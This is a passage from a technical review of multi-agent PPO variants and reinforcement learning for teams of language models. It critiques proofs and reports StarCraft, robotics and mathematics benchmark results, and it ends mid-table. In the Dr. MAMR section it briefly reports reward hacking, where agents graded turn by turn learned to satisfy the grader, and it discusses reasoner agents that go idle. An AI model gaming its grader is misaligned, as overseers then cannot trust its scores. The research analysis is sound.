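Here $U_j$ is the gain that agent $j$'s probability ratios predict, and $\xi$ is the largest possible advantage. $\alpha$ adds up how far all $N$ policies have moved, measured by total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that a policy shifts from some actions to others. Updates therefore need to limit the sum over the team, and Sun and colleagues recommend setting the clipping range according to the number of agents. In their StarCraft experiments, the best range depended strongly on team size.

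The bound is more useful for explaining the recommendation than for guaranteeing progress. The predicted gains total at most $2\xi\alpha$. With ten agents and a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty is 990 times this maximum for any $\alpha$, so the right-hand side can never be positive. The practical advice rests instead on the experiments and the arithmetic of joint ratios.

Sun and colleagues also found that IPPO and MAPPO performed about equally well on maps of varied difficulty, and suggest that limiting how much the team's policies change in each update may matter more than how the critic is trained. However, Yu and colleagues found a 24-point gap between the two methods on 27m_vs_30m, so they do not perform equally well on every map.

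### Coordinating the size of the steps

If the joint ratio is what matters, the obvious remedy is to clip it directly. *Coordinated Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2021) introduced CoPPO, which starts from this idea. Each agent's objective contains the product of its own ratio and all its teammates' ratios, along with COMA's counterfactual advantage $A_i$.

The plain product causes two problems, the first of which is noise. Each ratio averages 1, and if each has a variance of 0.04, the variance of the product is $1.04^{m} - 1$ for $m$ teammates. This is 0.42 for nine teammates and about 48 for 99. Wu and colleagues correctly conclude that the variance grows exponentially, but the inequality they prove does not establish this. Their lower bound is the product of the separate variances, which shrinks as the team grows if each variance is below 1.

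The second problem is that fast learners can shut out slow ones. If the teammates' ratios already multiply to 1.5 and the limit is 1.2, a sample with a positive advantage gives the remaining agent no gradient, even though that agent has not moved yet. CoPPO therefore clips twice, first the teammates' product and then the whole:

$$g = \text{clip}\Big(\prod_{j \ne i} \rho_j,\; 1-\epsilon_2,\; 1+\epsilon_2\Big)$$

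$$L_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(g\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(g\rho_i, 1-\epsilon_1, 1+\epsilon_1)\, A_i\right)\right]$$

The inner range $\epsilon_2$ is smaller than the outer range $\epsilon_1$. If $\epsilon_2 = 0.1$ and $\epsilon_1 = 0.2$, a product of 1.5 for the other agents' ratios is clipped to 1.1, and the remaining agent can still raise its own ratio to 1.2/1.1 ≈ 1.09.

All agents still update at the same time, but the factor $g$ changes with every pass over the batch. In the game where one agent should act, this makes both agents slow down as they approach 0.5, if each gradient step is small. The cycle ends, but two identical agents stay at 0.5 and get a reward of only 0.5.

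Wu and colleagues tested CoPPO in a harder version of the penalty game, with four agents and nine actions each. The team earns 50 if all four agents match, −50 if exactly three match, and −40 otherwise. When one agent deviates from an action the others have agreed on, the penalty makes all four less likely to repeat what they just did. As the update makes the deviation less likely, that agent's ratio falls below 1, which reduces the penalty's effect on the three agents that were right. Over 100 runs, CoPPO earned clearly more than MAPPO, COMA and DOP, and its gradients varied least. CoPPO worked best with an intermediate inner range.

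The derivation of CoPPO's separate objectives assumes that the joint advantage is a weighted sum of the counterfactual advantages, with no negative weights. This assumption can fail even in simple games. Suppose two agents share a reward of 1 if both choose action A, 10 if both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ. If both choose at random, the average reward is 2.75, so choosing A together has a joint advantage of −1.75. Yet each agent's counterfactual advantage is +0.5, because switching alone would have produced a mismatch. CoPPO then encourages both agents to repeat a joint action that is worse than average.

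Wu and colleagues report better results than MAPPO on several StarCraft maps, including MMM2, and less variation between runs. A later comparison found only a small average gain over nine maps, from 88.7% to 90.5%.

### Updating one agent at a time

Alternating updates solved the two-agent game, but they require new data after each agent's update, so with ten agents, each would learn from only a tenth of the data. Heterogeneous-agent PPO (HAPPO), from Kuba and colleagues, updates all the agents in turn from a single batch.

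Updating agents one at a time relies on the decomposition from the analysis of gradient noise, in which the joint advantage is the sum of what each agent's action adds to the ones before it. If the first agent makes a change with a positive advantage, and each later agent finds one that is positive given all the earlier changes, the sum is positive too. The agents can update in any order, and the value doesn't have to split into separate parts as it does in VDN or QMIX.

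*Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (2023), which replaces HAPPO's clipping with another way of limiting each policy update, describes the decomposition as a tool that lets agents learn independently while improving the team. The two-agent game shows that this is true only if each agent accounts for the changes made before its own.

HAPPO does so by reweighting the old data. Agent $m$ maximises

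$$L_m = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_m M \hat{A},\; \text{clip}(\rho_m, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, M \hat{A}\right)\right], \qquad M = \prod_{j<m} \rho_j$$

where the product runs over the agents that have already updated. In the two-agent game, suppose agent 1 has just gone from 0.6 to 0.4. Samples in which it acted now get a weight of 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, and the others get 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. In the raw data, acting earned agent 2 an average of 0.4 and waiting earned it 0.6. In the reweighted data the averages are 0.6 and 0.4, so agent 2 moves in the opposite direction from the one it would have chosen in a simultaneous update.

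Kuba and colleagues prove that the new joint policy $\bar\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\bar\pi) \ge J(\pi) + \sum_{m=1}^{n}\left[L^{m} - C\, D_{\text{KL}}^{\max}(\pi_m, \bar\pi_m)\right], \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma \max|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $L^m$ is agent $m$'s expected advantage after the earlier updates. Any agent can keep its own term at zero by not changing, so the team never gets worse. But the proof requires exact advantages, and it penalises the largest policy change in any state. With a discount factor of 0.99, $C$ is 39,600 times the largest advantage, which would allow only minute steps. HAPPO drops the penalty and clips instead, so the guarantee does not cover the algorithm that people run.

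Kuba and colleagues report that HAPPO and a related method, HATRPO, which limits the KL divergence directly, outperformed IPPO, MAPPO and MADDPG on all their tasks. Later tests by other groups suggest a smaller advantage when every agent has its own network. In *FP3O* (Feng, Xing and colleagues, 2023), HAPPO scored 4,409 on a simulated cheetah controlled by six agents, against 4,104 for MAPPO, and the two had equal win rates on three of six StarCraft maps.

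Sequential updates also take longer, because no agent can start until the previous one has finished. Simultaneous updates can run in parallel, or in a single pass if the agents share a network.

### Correcting for the agents that went first

HAPPO's weights account for what the earlier agents' updated policies would do in the current step, but the advantage estimate is still calculated as if those agents will follow their old policies afterwards. *Order Matters* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2023) shows that, as a result, one agent's update can offset the improvements that earlier agents made, even though the team as a whole has an improvement guarantee.

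Their algorithm, agent-by-agent policy optimisation (A2PO), recomputes the advantage before each agent's turn. It changes the weights on the residuals $\delta$ in generalised advantage estimation:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^k \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{k} \lambda \min(1, R_{t+j})\Big)\, \delta_{t+k}$$

$R_{t+j}$ is the joint probability ratio, at step $t+j$, of the agents that have already updated. Suppose their joint probability of taking the actions they took in the next step has halved. With the usual values of 0.99 for $\gamma$ and 0.95 for $\lambda$, that step's residual then gets a weight of 0.47 instead of 0.94. Residuals from futures that the new policies are unlikely to produce count for less. The limit of 1 keeps the weights from growing too large, but it adds some bias.

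A2PO also clips the earlier agents' joint ratio, as CoPPO does, and makes two choices about order:

- It alternates between picking the agent with the largest average advantage in absolute terms and picking one at random. Always picking the largest can make learning converge too early.
- It gives earlier agents a narrower clipping range, because everyone who follows has to cope with their changes. The range for the $k$-th of $n$ agents is $\epsilon c + \epsilon(1-c)k/n$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $c = 0.5$, the first of ten agents gets 0.11 and the last gets 0.2.

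The StarCraft rows below give median win rates in percent for agents that shared a network. The football agents had separate networks and played full five-on-five games.

| Task | MAPPO | CoPPO | HAPPO | A2PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m_vs_9m | 84.4 | 84.4 | 96.9 | 100 |
| MMM2 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 51.6 | 98.4 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 82.8 | 84.4 | 37.5 | 93.8 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 93.8 | 93.8 | 90.6 | 100 |
| Average of nine StarCraft maps | 88.7 | 90.5 | 81.9 | 96.9 |
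| Football: goals | 1.95 | 4.42 | 2.68 | 9.01 |
| Football: successful passes (%) | 19.3 | 35.0 | 48.9 | 67.1 |

The football results are more striking because passing requires two agents to change together. Removing one component at a time showed that the advantage correction, the choice of order and the varying clipping range each contributed. Adding the correction to HAPPO improved it significantly, whereas a similar correction for all agents did not generally help MAPPO or CoPPO. A2PO's final performance was also at least as good as that of a method that collects new data after every agent's update. Wang and colleagues divided large teams into blocks and updated one block at a time to keep training time comparable with that of the other algorithms.

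### When the agents share a network

HAPPO and A2PO both assume that updating one agent doesn't change its teammates' policies. This is false when the agents share a network, because each update changes every agent's policy. The last agent in the sequence starts from a policy that all the earlier updates have already changed, and the agents updated earlier keep changing during later agents' updates.

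Feng and colleagues measured this by training HAPPO with a fully shared network on the StarCraft map 3s5z, where the team has eight agents. After each agent's turn, they recorded the KL divergence between its new policy and its old one. The divergence grew over the sequence of updates and was largest for agents 6 and 7.

Their own algorithm, full-pipeline PPO (FP3O), replaces the sequence with two parallel steps. It first splits the joint advantage into one part per agent, $A_i$, for example equally. In the first step, every agent updates on its own ratio and its own part, as in MAPPO. In the second, every agent updates again, taking into account what its teammates became in the first step:

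$$L_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left((\rho_i R - 1)\,\rho_j A_i,\; (\text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, R - 1)\,\rho_j A_i\right)\right]$$

Here $j$ is a teammate paired with agent $i$, and $R$ is the product of the remaining agents' ratios. Both $\rho_j$ and $R$ stay fixed at their values after the first step. The algorithm skips the second step if a test on the batch suggests that the first-step policies work together less well than the old ones did.

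Feng and colleagues prove that the exact version never makes the team worse, whether or not the agents share parameters. The practical version uses the first-step policies in place of policies that are still changing, and replaces a constraint with the test. The test matched the original constraint more often with larger batches. The table shows median win rates in percent for three ways of sharing.

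| Map | Algorithm | Shared network | Shared except for the last layers | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | MAPPO | 93.8 | 93.8 | 93.8 |
| | HAPPO | 87.5 | 0.0 | 90.6 |
| | FP3O | 100 | 96.9 | 100 |
| 5m_vs_6m | MAPPO | 81.3 | 87.5 | 62.5 |
| | HAPPO | 18.8 | 31.3 | 68.8 |
| | FP3O | 93.8 | 93.8 | 90.6 |
| 6h_vs_8z | MAPPO | 87.5 | 15.6 | 43.8 |
| | HAPPO | 53.1 | 9.4 | 43.8 |
| | FP3O | 90.6 | 81.3 | 87.5 |

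FP3O had or tied for the best average in 32 of the 36 combinations of task and network type. Half of the combinations used simulated robots and half used StarCraft maps. FP3O's lead was largest where the other methods failed altogether.

HAPPO's failures with shared networks are harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues got 87.5% on 5m_vs_6m with this setup, where Feng and colleagues got 18.8%. A2PO did very well on StarCraft with shared networks, although its proof does not cover them. How a developer implements the sequence therefore matters a great deal. One option is to have the agents take turns making a single pass over the batch, instead of each completing all its passes in one turn. If agents share a network, MAPPO with a narrower clipping range is still the simplest method to try first.

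### Noise that builds up along the sequence

Even with separate networks, HAPPO has another problem. Agents that update later have noisier weighted advantages, because the weight $M$ is a product of ratios. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (Le and Ta, 2026) constructs a game in which the average weight under the new policies grows by at least half with each agent's update. The ratios compound because all the agents respond to the same advantage and move in the same direction.

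They also measured the noise in simulated robots whose joints are separate agents. After they scaled the advantages to a standard deviation of 1 for the first agent, the largest variance for later agents reached about 10 on a walker with six agents, about 100 on an ant with eight, and more than a million on a humanoid with 17. HAPPO draws a new random order for each update, so the noise does not always affect the same agent, but some agents still train on very noisy advantages in every update.

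Le and Ta replace $M$ with $\min(M, 1)$, which adds no new settings. Earlier agents' changes can then reduce a sample's weight but never increase it, and the variance stays below the square of the largest advantage regardless of team size.

The drawback of the limit is that it biases the gradient. In the two-agent game, when agent 1 goes from 0.6 to 0.4, HAPPO's weights of 0.67 and 1.5 give agent 2 a gradient of +0.2. With the limit, the weights are 0.67 and 1, and the gradient is exactly 0. Agent 2 no longer repeats agent 1's change, but it doesn't yet respond to it either. The delay is short in this case because agent 2's next update uses new data, which show that it is now better to act.

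Clip-HAPPO, which adds this limit to HAPPO, performed best overall on nine simulated robot tasks and on two of three very hard StarCraft maps. On the third, 27m_vs_30m, it avoided HAPPO's instability, although MAPPO did slightly better. On small tasks with up to three agents, the differences were negligible, as the explanation predicts. Le and Ta also ran fewer parallel environments to reduce the data per update, which makes noise more harmful. With half as many environments, clip-HAPPO beat HAPPO on five of six tasks, and with a quarter as many, on four of six. Some of these comparisons may use as few as three seeds.

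The exponential growth is a worst case, and Le and Ta point out that noisy updates do not always destabilise training and sometimes help exploration. A limit of 1 may be too strict for teams whose weights stay moderate. Logging the variance of $M\hat{A}$ by position in the sequence would show whether a team needs the limit.

Off-policy algorithms can avoid the weights. *Hierarchical Lead Critic based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eckel and Meeß, 2026) also updates agents in a random sequence, but its critic predicts the value of any combination of actions. After each update, the algorithm draws a new action from the latest policy and uses the critic to evaluate it. PPO's critic predicts only the value of the state, so PPO has to reweight the actions the team took.

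### How small the steps would have to be

Wang and colleagues derive comparable bounds for several of these algorithms. Each bound limits how far the team's true return can differ from the return that the algorithm's objective predicts. An update is certain to help only if the predicted gain is larger than the bound. The table gives the bounds for ten agents and a discount factor of 0.99, as multiples of the largest possible advantage.

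| Change in each agent's policy (total variation) | Largest gain the objective could predict | MAPPO's error bound | CoPPO's and HAPPO's error bound | A2PO's error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.0001 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.036 | 0.020 |

MAPPO's error bound is always twice the largest possible gain, so this analysis never guarantees an improvement. The other three methods are better in theory because their error shrinks much faster than the gain as the steps get smaller. A2PO's figures leave out a further error from its approximate advantages.

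But a change of 0.001 shifts only a tenth of a percentage point of probability. A clipping range of 0.2 lets a policy that is evenly split between two actions shift ten percentage points, a hundred times as much. None of the bounds guarantees anything at that size. The bounds also assume the advantages are known exactly, but in training they come from a critic that may be wrong. The proofs are a good reason to try these methods, but the evidence that the methods work comes from the experiments.

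### Settling on the wrong joint policy

Even with exact advantages and tiny steps, an ordered team may stop at a poor solution. The guarantees lead at best to a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing alone. For their method, Le and Ta prove a rate: after $K$ updates, no agent can gain more than an amount proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{N \log |\mathcal{A}|}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{K}}$$

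by changing alone, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions per agent. Halving this amount takes four times as many updates.

An equilibrium can be far from the best joint policy. In the game where exactly one agent should act, each agent acting half the time is an equilibrium, but it earns an average of 0.5 instead of 1. Sampling noise will usually move a team away from that equilibrium, but not easily from the second-best pair of actions in the climbing game, where both MAPPO and HAPPO got stuck. Taking turns stops agents from undoing good changes, but it doesn't help them make a change that raises the reward only if both make it. The optimistic updates described earlier address that problem.

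Su and colleagues prove that alternating updates converge to an equilibrium if each agent can choose its best change without seeing the part of the state that only its partner controls. When there are several equilibria, they make the policy changes less greedy, which raises the chance of reaching the best equilibrium. Their tests use small models with known rules, and exact policy improvement instead of PPO.

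Le and Ta cite a stronger guarantee, a proof that sequential updates reach the best joint policy if each agent's policy depends on the actions that earlier agents have just chosen, as in the Multi-Agent Transformer. They describe convergence to the best joint policy as an open question for agents that act only on their own observations.

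## The same failures in teams of language models

Most research on training teams of language models uses GRPO instead of PPO. GRPO gives every message from every agent in an attempt the same advantage, so a successful attempt reinforces even a blank message or a mistake that a teammate corrected. The problems of spurious reward and lazy agents therefore carry over from PPO. Agents that learn at the same time can still undo each other's progress, though the experiments described here don't measure this separately.

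Unlike StarCraft units, language-model agents usually take turns, so each can read what the others have written before it acts. They also start from a model that can already do much of the task, so when one is idle, a complete lack of skill is a less likely cause.

Long tasks make the single score less informative. Zhang's survey of credit assignment describes tasks of 10 to more than 100 turns, which routinely use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. With one score for the whole task, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. The survey covers work up to July 2026, and only four of its 56 core credit-assignment methods are for multiple agents. Commercial systems are also far larger than the two- or three-agent teams in these experiments. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, the Chinese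 company Moonshot reports up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 coordinated steps for its Kimi K2.6 system.

### A reasoner that stops reasoning

ReMA (Wan et al., 2025) uses two agents to solve mathematics problems. A planner, called the meta-thinking agent, breaks the problem into steps and checks progress, while a reasoner does the calculations. They take turns until the planner ends the dialogue. Both agents run on the same network with different instructions and learn from a single reward for the final answer.

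Zhang and colleagues found that ReMA's reasoner often leaves its turns blank or repeats what the planner wrote. In one example, the task is to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The planner accounts for the repeated L but not the repeated E, and computes 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoner writes nothing, the planner ends the dialogue, and the reasoner gives 2,520 as the answer. The correct answer is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260. The reasoner could have caught the mistake by counting the letters itself.

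To measure laziness, Zhang and colleagues block the model's attention to one message as it produces the next, then compute the KL divergence between its predictions with and without the block. A small divergence means the message had little influence. The divergence measures influence, not quality, so a misleading message can also score high.

Before training, both agents had substantial influence. After ReMA training, the reasoner had much less influence than the planner, and accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 problems, fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. Instructions that forbade trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6%. These changes amount to three and six problems, so the scores alone are weak evidence that laziness did any harm.

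During training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly at first, then fell almost to zero while the planner's grew. The team's reward collapsed to zero after 150 steps, or after 20 with a smaller model of 3 billion parameters. Laziness alone can't explain this collapse, since a planner that did all the work could still earn rewards.

The laziness occurred even though the agents shared weights. One network plays both roles, so the reasoner has every skill that the planner has. But the roles have different instructions, so the network can contribute a lot in one role and little in the other.

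Zhang and colleagues also tried grading each turn with a separate model that judges reasoning steps. Training collapsed after 30 steps, which they attribute to reward hacking, where agents learn to satisfy the grader instead of solving the problem. Another possible cause is that their formula adds the grade to the probability ratio instead of the advantage. With a grade of 0.5, an unchanged policy has a ratio of 1.5, which is above a clipping limit of 1.2. Messages with a positive advantage then contribute no gradient, so the team learns only from messages with a negative advantage. If the code follows the formula, the experiment isn't evidence against grading individual turns.

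### Does averaging over turns make agents lazy?

Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to a detail of ReMA's objective. Suppose dialogue $i$ has $T_i$ turns and advantage $\hat A_i$. Apart from a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, its contribution to the objective is

$$L_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\left(c_{i,1} + c_{i,2} + \dots + c_{i,T_i}\right)$$

Here $c_{i,t}$ is PPO's clipped term for turn $t$, computed from $\hat A_i$ and the average probability ratio of the turn's tokens. ReMA maximises the average of $L_i$ over a group of dialogues. The factor $1/T_i$ stops long dialogues from dominating the update, but it also makes each turn of a short dialogue count more than each turn of a long one.

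Their theorem compares two dialogues that share a beginning and earn the same reward, one with $T_S$ turns and a longer one with $T_L$. Each gradient is divided by the number of turns in its dialogue, so the short dialogue gives a larger gradient at a given turn unless the long one's gradient before division is at least $T_L/T_S$ times the short one's. Lazy dialogues tend to be short, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that training favours them.

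However, the theorem is only about the size of the gradient. The table shows the push on each turn when two of four dialogues are correct.

| Dialogue | Turns | Advantage | Push on each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 2 | +1 | +0.50 |
| Long, correct | 6 | +1 | +0.17 |
| Short, wrong | 2 | −1 | −0.50 |
| Long, wrong | 6 | −1 | −0.17 |

Zhang and colleagues' theorem implies that a failed short dialogue gets a larger penalty than a failed long one, although they say the opposite. The short dialogue has the larger gradient, which lowers its probability when it fails. In this example, the pushes for and against short dialogues cancel, so dividing by the number of turns does not by itself create a preference for them.

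Dividing by the number of turns can create a bias toward lazy behavior if a dialogue's length depends on its outcome. Suppose a lazy opening succeeds half the time, and the dialogue lasts two turns when it succeeds and six when it fails. If the advantage is +1 for success and −1 for failure, dividing by the number of turns gives +0.50 and −0.17. The average push on that opening is (0.50 − 0.17)/2 = +0.17, although its success rate is no better than average.

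In the first 20 steps of training, dialogues with a lazy agent did have fewer turns than the others. A proper test of the explanation would have to compare the lengths of correct and incorrect dialogues among those with a lazy agent.

### The three parts of Dr. MAMR

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Dr. MAMR, changes ReMA's training in three ways:

- It drops the factor $1/T_i$.
- It adds a bonus for influence. For each message, the algorithm compares the log-probability of the next message with and without that message in the history. A single dialogue gives an unreliable estimate, so the algorithm averages over messages with nearly the same meaning from other dialogues. Zhang and colleagues call this "Shapley-inspired", but it doesn't average over groups of agents as a Shapley value does.
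- It lets the reasoner start afresh by producing a special marker, after which it should ignore its earlier work. The reasoner earns +1 if hiding that work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and −1 in the opposite cases.

After standardising all three signals, the algorithm adds them up:

$$A = \tilde A + 0.1\,\tilde C + 0.1\,\tilde R$$

where $\tilde A$ is the usual advantage, $\tilde C$ the influence bonus and $\tilde R$ the restart reward.

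The influence formula has the wrong sign as printed. It takes the next message's log-probability without the message being scored and subtracts the log-probability with it. If these are −14 and −10, the result is −4, so an influential message would lose reward. Reversing the subtraction fixes the error.

The table gives average scores over seven mathematics tests for three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model.

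| Parameters | ReMA | Single agent with GRPO | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 42.62 | 45.70 | 48.07 |
| 7 billion | 51.97 | 55.08 | 58.43 |
| 14 billion | 57.24 | 58.05 | 62.49 |

On average, ReMA's team scored worse than a single agent at every model size, and Dr. MAMR's scored better. But the averages weight every test equally, even though AIME24 has 30 problems, AMC23 has 40 and GSM8K has 1,319. With the 7-billion-parameter model, Dr. MAMR solved one more AIME24 problem and three more AMC23 problems than the single agent. Those four problems account for about 1.5 points of its 3.35-point lead in average score.

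Zhang and colleagues also removed one part at a time from the 7-billion-parameter version and reported results on four of the tests. The last column is the average of the four scores.

| Version | AIME24, out of 30 | AMC23, out of 40 | Average of four tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. MAMR | 6 | 25 | 50.0 |
| Without restarts | 5 | 23 | 47.2 |
| Single agent with GRPO | 5 | 22 | 46.2 |
| With the factor $1/T_i$ | 4 | 22 | 45.0 |
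| Without the influence bonus | 4 | 21 | 43.6 |
| ReMA | 4 | 20 | 41.0 |

Both changes aimed at laziness seem to help, since the team falls behind a single agent without either of them. Without restarts, the team is only about one point ahead. To teach restarts, Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on dialogues into which GPT-4o had inserted mistakes followed by a fresh start. The single agent apparently had no such examples, so part of Dr. MAMR's lead may come from extra training data rather than better teamwork.

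### One baseline for agents with different jobs

GRPO can also become unstable when some agents act more often than others. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a team of three agents that answers questions by searching for information. A verifier calls a search agent if it judges that the team needs more evidence, and an answer agent otherwise. The search agent may act three times in one attempt and never in another. The average reward over its steps can therefore differ a lot from the average over the team's attempts.

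GRPO standardises every advantage with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards over all attempts at a question. Let $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ be the same quantities over only the steps at which agent $k$ acted. Feng and colleagues show that the average squared size of the agent's gradient is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert g_k\rVert^2 \approx \mathbb{E}\lVert z_k\rVert^2\;\frac{\sigma_k^2+(\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

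where $z_k$ is the gradient before multiplication by the advantage. This leaves out a term for the correlation between gradients and rewards, which they found to be small in practice.

Suppose a team makes eight attempts and seven succeed, so $\mu = 0.875$ and $\sigma = 0.33$. The search agent acts once in one of the successful attempts and three times in the failed one, so over its own four steps, $\mu_k = 0.25$ and $\sigma_k = 0.43$.

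| Normalisation | Advantage of the step in the successful attempt | Advantage of each step in the failed attempt | Average squared advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's mean and deviation | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 |
| Search agent's own | +1.73 | −0.58 | 1.0 |

With the team's numbers, the search agent's gradient is typically about 2.3 times as large as it should be, and nearly all of it pushes the agent away from whatever it did. Dr. MAS uses the agent's own numbers instead:

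$$\hat A_k = \frac{R-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Feng and colleagues describe a mismatch that can grow without limit, but it is bounded if rewards are only 0 or 1. The factor is then at most 7 with eight attempts, and at most 4 with the five attempts per question in their search experiments. A factor of 4 would double the gradient. Larger spikes would need some further cause.

The experiments compared single agents with teams on mathematics and search. In the mathematics teams, a solver and a verifier work together. The table gives average accuracy in percent over 16 sampled answers per problem.

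| Task and model size | Networks | Single agent with GRPO | Team with GRPO | Team with Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 billion | shared | 55.9 | 56.8 | 59.0 |
| | separate | | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Mathematics, 8 billion | shared | 56.6 | 57.8 | 62.3 |
| | separate | | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, 3 billion | shared | 32.5 | 34.8 | 36.7 |
| | separate | | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, 7 billion | shared | 42.1 | 41.5 | 42.5 |
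| | separate | | 28.0 | 43.8 |

Dr. MAS improved the average in all eight comparisons and removed most of the gradient spikes. Its reported 15.2% gain on search is relative and depends heavily on the last row, where training with GRPO led the team to stop calling the search agent altogether, so one agent's decisions left another idle. Without that row, the gain is about 4.8%.

In the same setting, accuracy rose from 28.0% to 39.1% using only the agent's own mean, to 42.9% using only its own standard deviation, and to 43.8% using both. Sampling 16 answers per problem makes each score more precise, but it doesn't measure how much the scores would vary if the team were trained again from scratch.

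The method also made it practical to give agents different models. A team with a 7-billion-parameter verifier and two 3-billion-parameter assistants performed almost as well as three 7-billion-parameter models, at 41.8% lower cost.

Per-agent normalisation does not measure each agent's contribution. With rewards of 0 and 1, a message in a successful attempt never gets a negative advantage, even if the message was wrong. If an agent acts only in failed attempts, its rewards don't vary and it learns nothing from them. In ReMA, the planner and the reasoner take the same number of turns in every dialogue, so they would get identical advantages and the method would not stop the reasoner from idling. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that credit assignment across agents and turns remains unsolved.

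### Bringing back the critic

PPO's critic can give each turn its own advantage, while GRPO uses a single score for all turns. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the two algorithms on single agents that shop online or solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. PPO was more stable than GRPO, whose runs often collapsed abruptly, especially when the model reasoned at length. Variants of GRPO did not solve the problem.

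Li and colleagues also changed what the critic predicts. PPO for language models usually treats each token as an action. In a task with several turns, the next state may then differ by one token or by a whole block of text from a website or tool, which makes prediction harder. Turn-PPO treats a complete reply as one action. The critic makes one prediction per turn, after reading everything up to that point, and every token in the reply gets the same advantage. Turn-PPO needs the same amount of computation as token-level PPO.

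In a team that takes turns, this calculation would also distinguish between the agents' contributions. Suppose the critic estimates the chance of success at 0.5 before the planner's turn and 0.7 after it. The reasoner then writes nothing, so the estimate stays at 0.7, and the planner finishes the problem correctly. With no discount and $\lambda = 0$, the three turns get advantages of +0.2, 0 and +0.3. GRPO would give all three turns the same positive advantage.

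The benefit depends on $\lambda$ and on the critic. With $\lambda = 1$, the blank turn gets an advantage of 1 − 0.7 = +0.3 for its teammate's success. With $\lambda = 0$, any error in the critic's predictions directly affects the advantages. Li and colleagues tested only single agents, so the case for using Turn-PPO in teams is inferred from how PPO works.

*MAPoRL* does train a team with PPO. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, had agents answer a question separately, then read each other's answers and revise their own over several turns. Each agent has its own policy and critic for every turn. A verifier model estimates how likely each answer is to be correct. The reward for agent $i$'s answer at turn $t$ combines its own score $v_{t,i}$ with the team's average scores $\bar v$ in later turns:

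$$R_{t,i} = \frac{v_{t,i} + \sum_{t'>t}\gamma^{t'-t}\,\bar v_{t'}}{\sum_{t'\ge t}\gamma^{t'-t}}$$

Suppose an agent's first answer scores 0.2, and the two agents score 0.9 and 0.7 in the second turn, which is the last. The second-turn average is 0.8, so with no discount the first answer gets a reward of (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5. Teammates' answers from the same turn don't count because the agent could not have influenced them. Excluding them removes some spurious reward, but a teammate who would have improved anyway still raises the agent's reward.

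Park and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-3-mini, on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and on judging whether one statement follows from another (ANLI). Without training, discussion did not reliably help. The next table shows three agents' accuracy on the kind of task they had not trained on.

| Trained on | Tested on | Agents | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | GSM8K | untrained | 67.7 | 68.8 | 64.0 |
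| | | trained | 67.7 | 71.2 | 72.0 |
| GSM8K | ANLI | untrained | 48.2 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| | | trained | 48.2 | 49.9 | 50.7 |

Training taught the models to make better use of each other's answers, but it did not make them better at mathematics on their own. Without discussion, they scored 60.4% and 61.1% on GSM8K, against 60.9% for the original model. By contrast, fine-tuning to imitate 1,280 successful discussions lowered accuracy in both the second and third turns.

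Park and colleagues also tested extra incentives. When they rewarded agents for adopting a correct majority's answer and penalised them for abandoning it, agents gave up a right answer despite a correct majority in 2.7% of responses, down from 5.3%. An incentive for persuading others of a right answer did not help.

Park and colleagues also argue that agents need to train together, using a game in which collaborating yields less reward than working alone until the team has collaborated often enough. An agent facing a fixed partner who collaborates 50% to 70% of the time does best by mostly avoiding collaboration. This resembles relative overgeneralisation, where a partner's current behavior makes the better joint plan look bad. Two agents that adapt to each other collaborate much more. But Park and colleagues calculated this outcome as an equilibrium instead of training agents to reach it,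 so their result doesn't show that PPO would find it.

### Learning from a joint reward alone

MAGRPO trains a team on one joint reward without trying to divide it among the agents (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). It subtracts the group's average return from the return of each joint answer and gives every agent the result as its advantage. MAGRPO has no probability ratio and no clipping, so it is closer to a plain policy gradient than to PPO, despite its name.

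In one experiment, two small models wrote a short and a detailed summary of the same post. The models reached 94.5% of the maximum return, compared with 23.2% for untrained agents working in parallel. But the reward measured only lengths, shared vocabulary and transition words, so a high return doesn't mean the summaries were good.

The programming experiments use a more meaningful measure, the share of tests that the code passes. One agent writes a helper function and another writes the main function, and neither sees the other's work. HumanEval is a standard set of problems, and Liu and colleagues assembled CoopHumanEval from problems that divide naturally into parts. The scores for MAGRPO are averages over ten runs.

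| System | HumanEval (%) | CoopHumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
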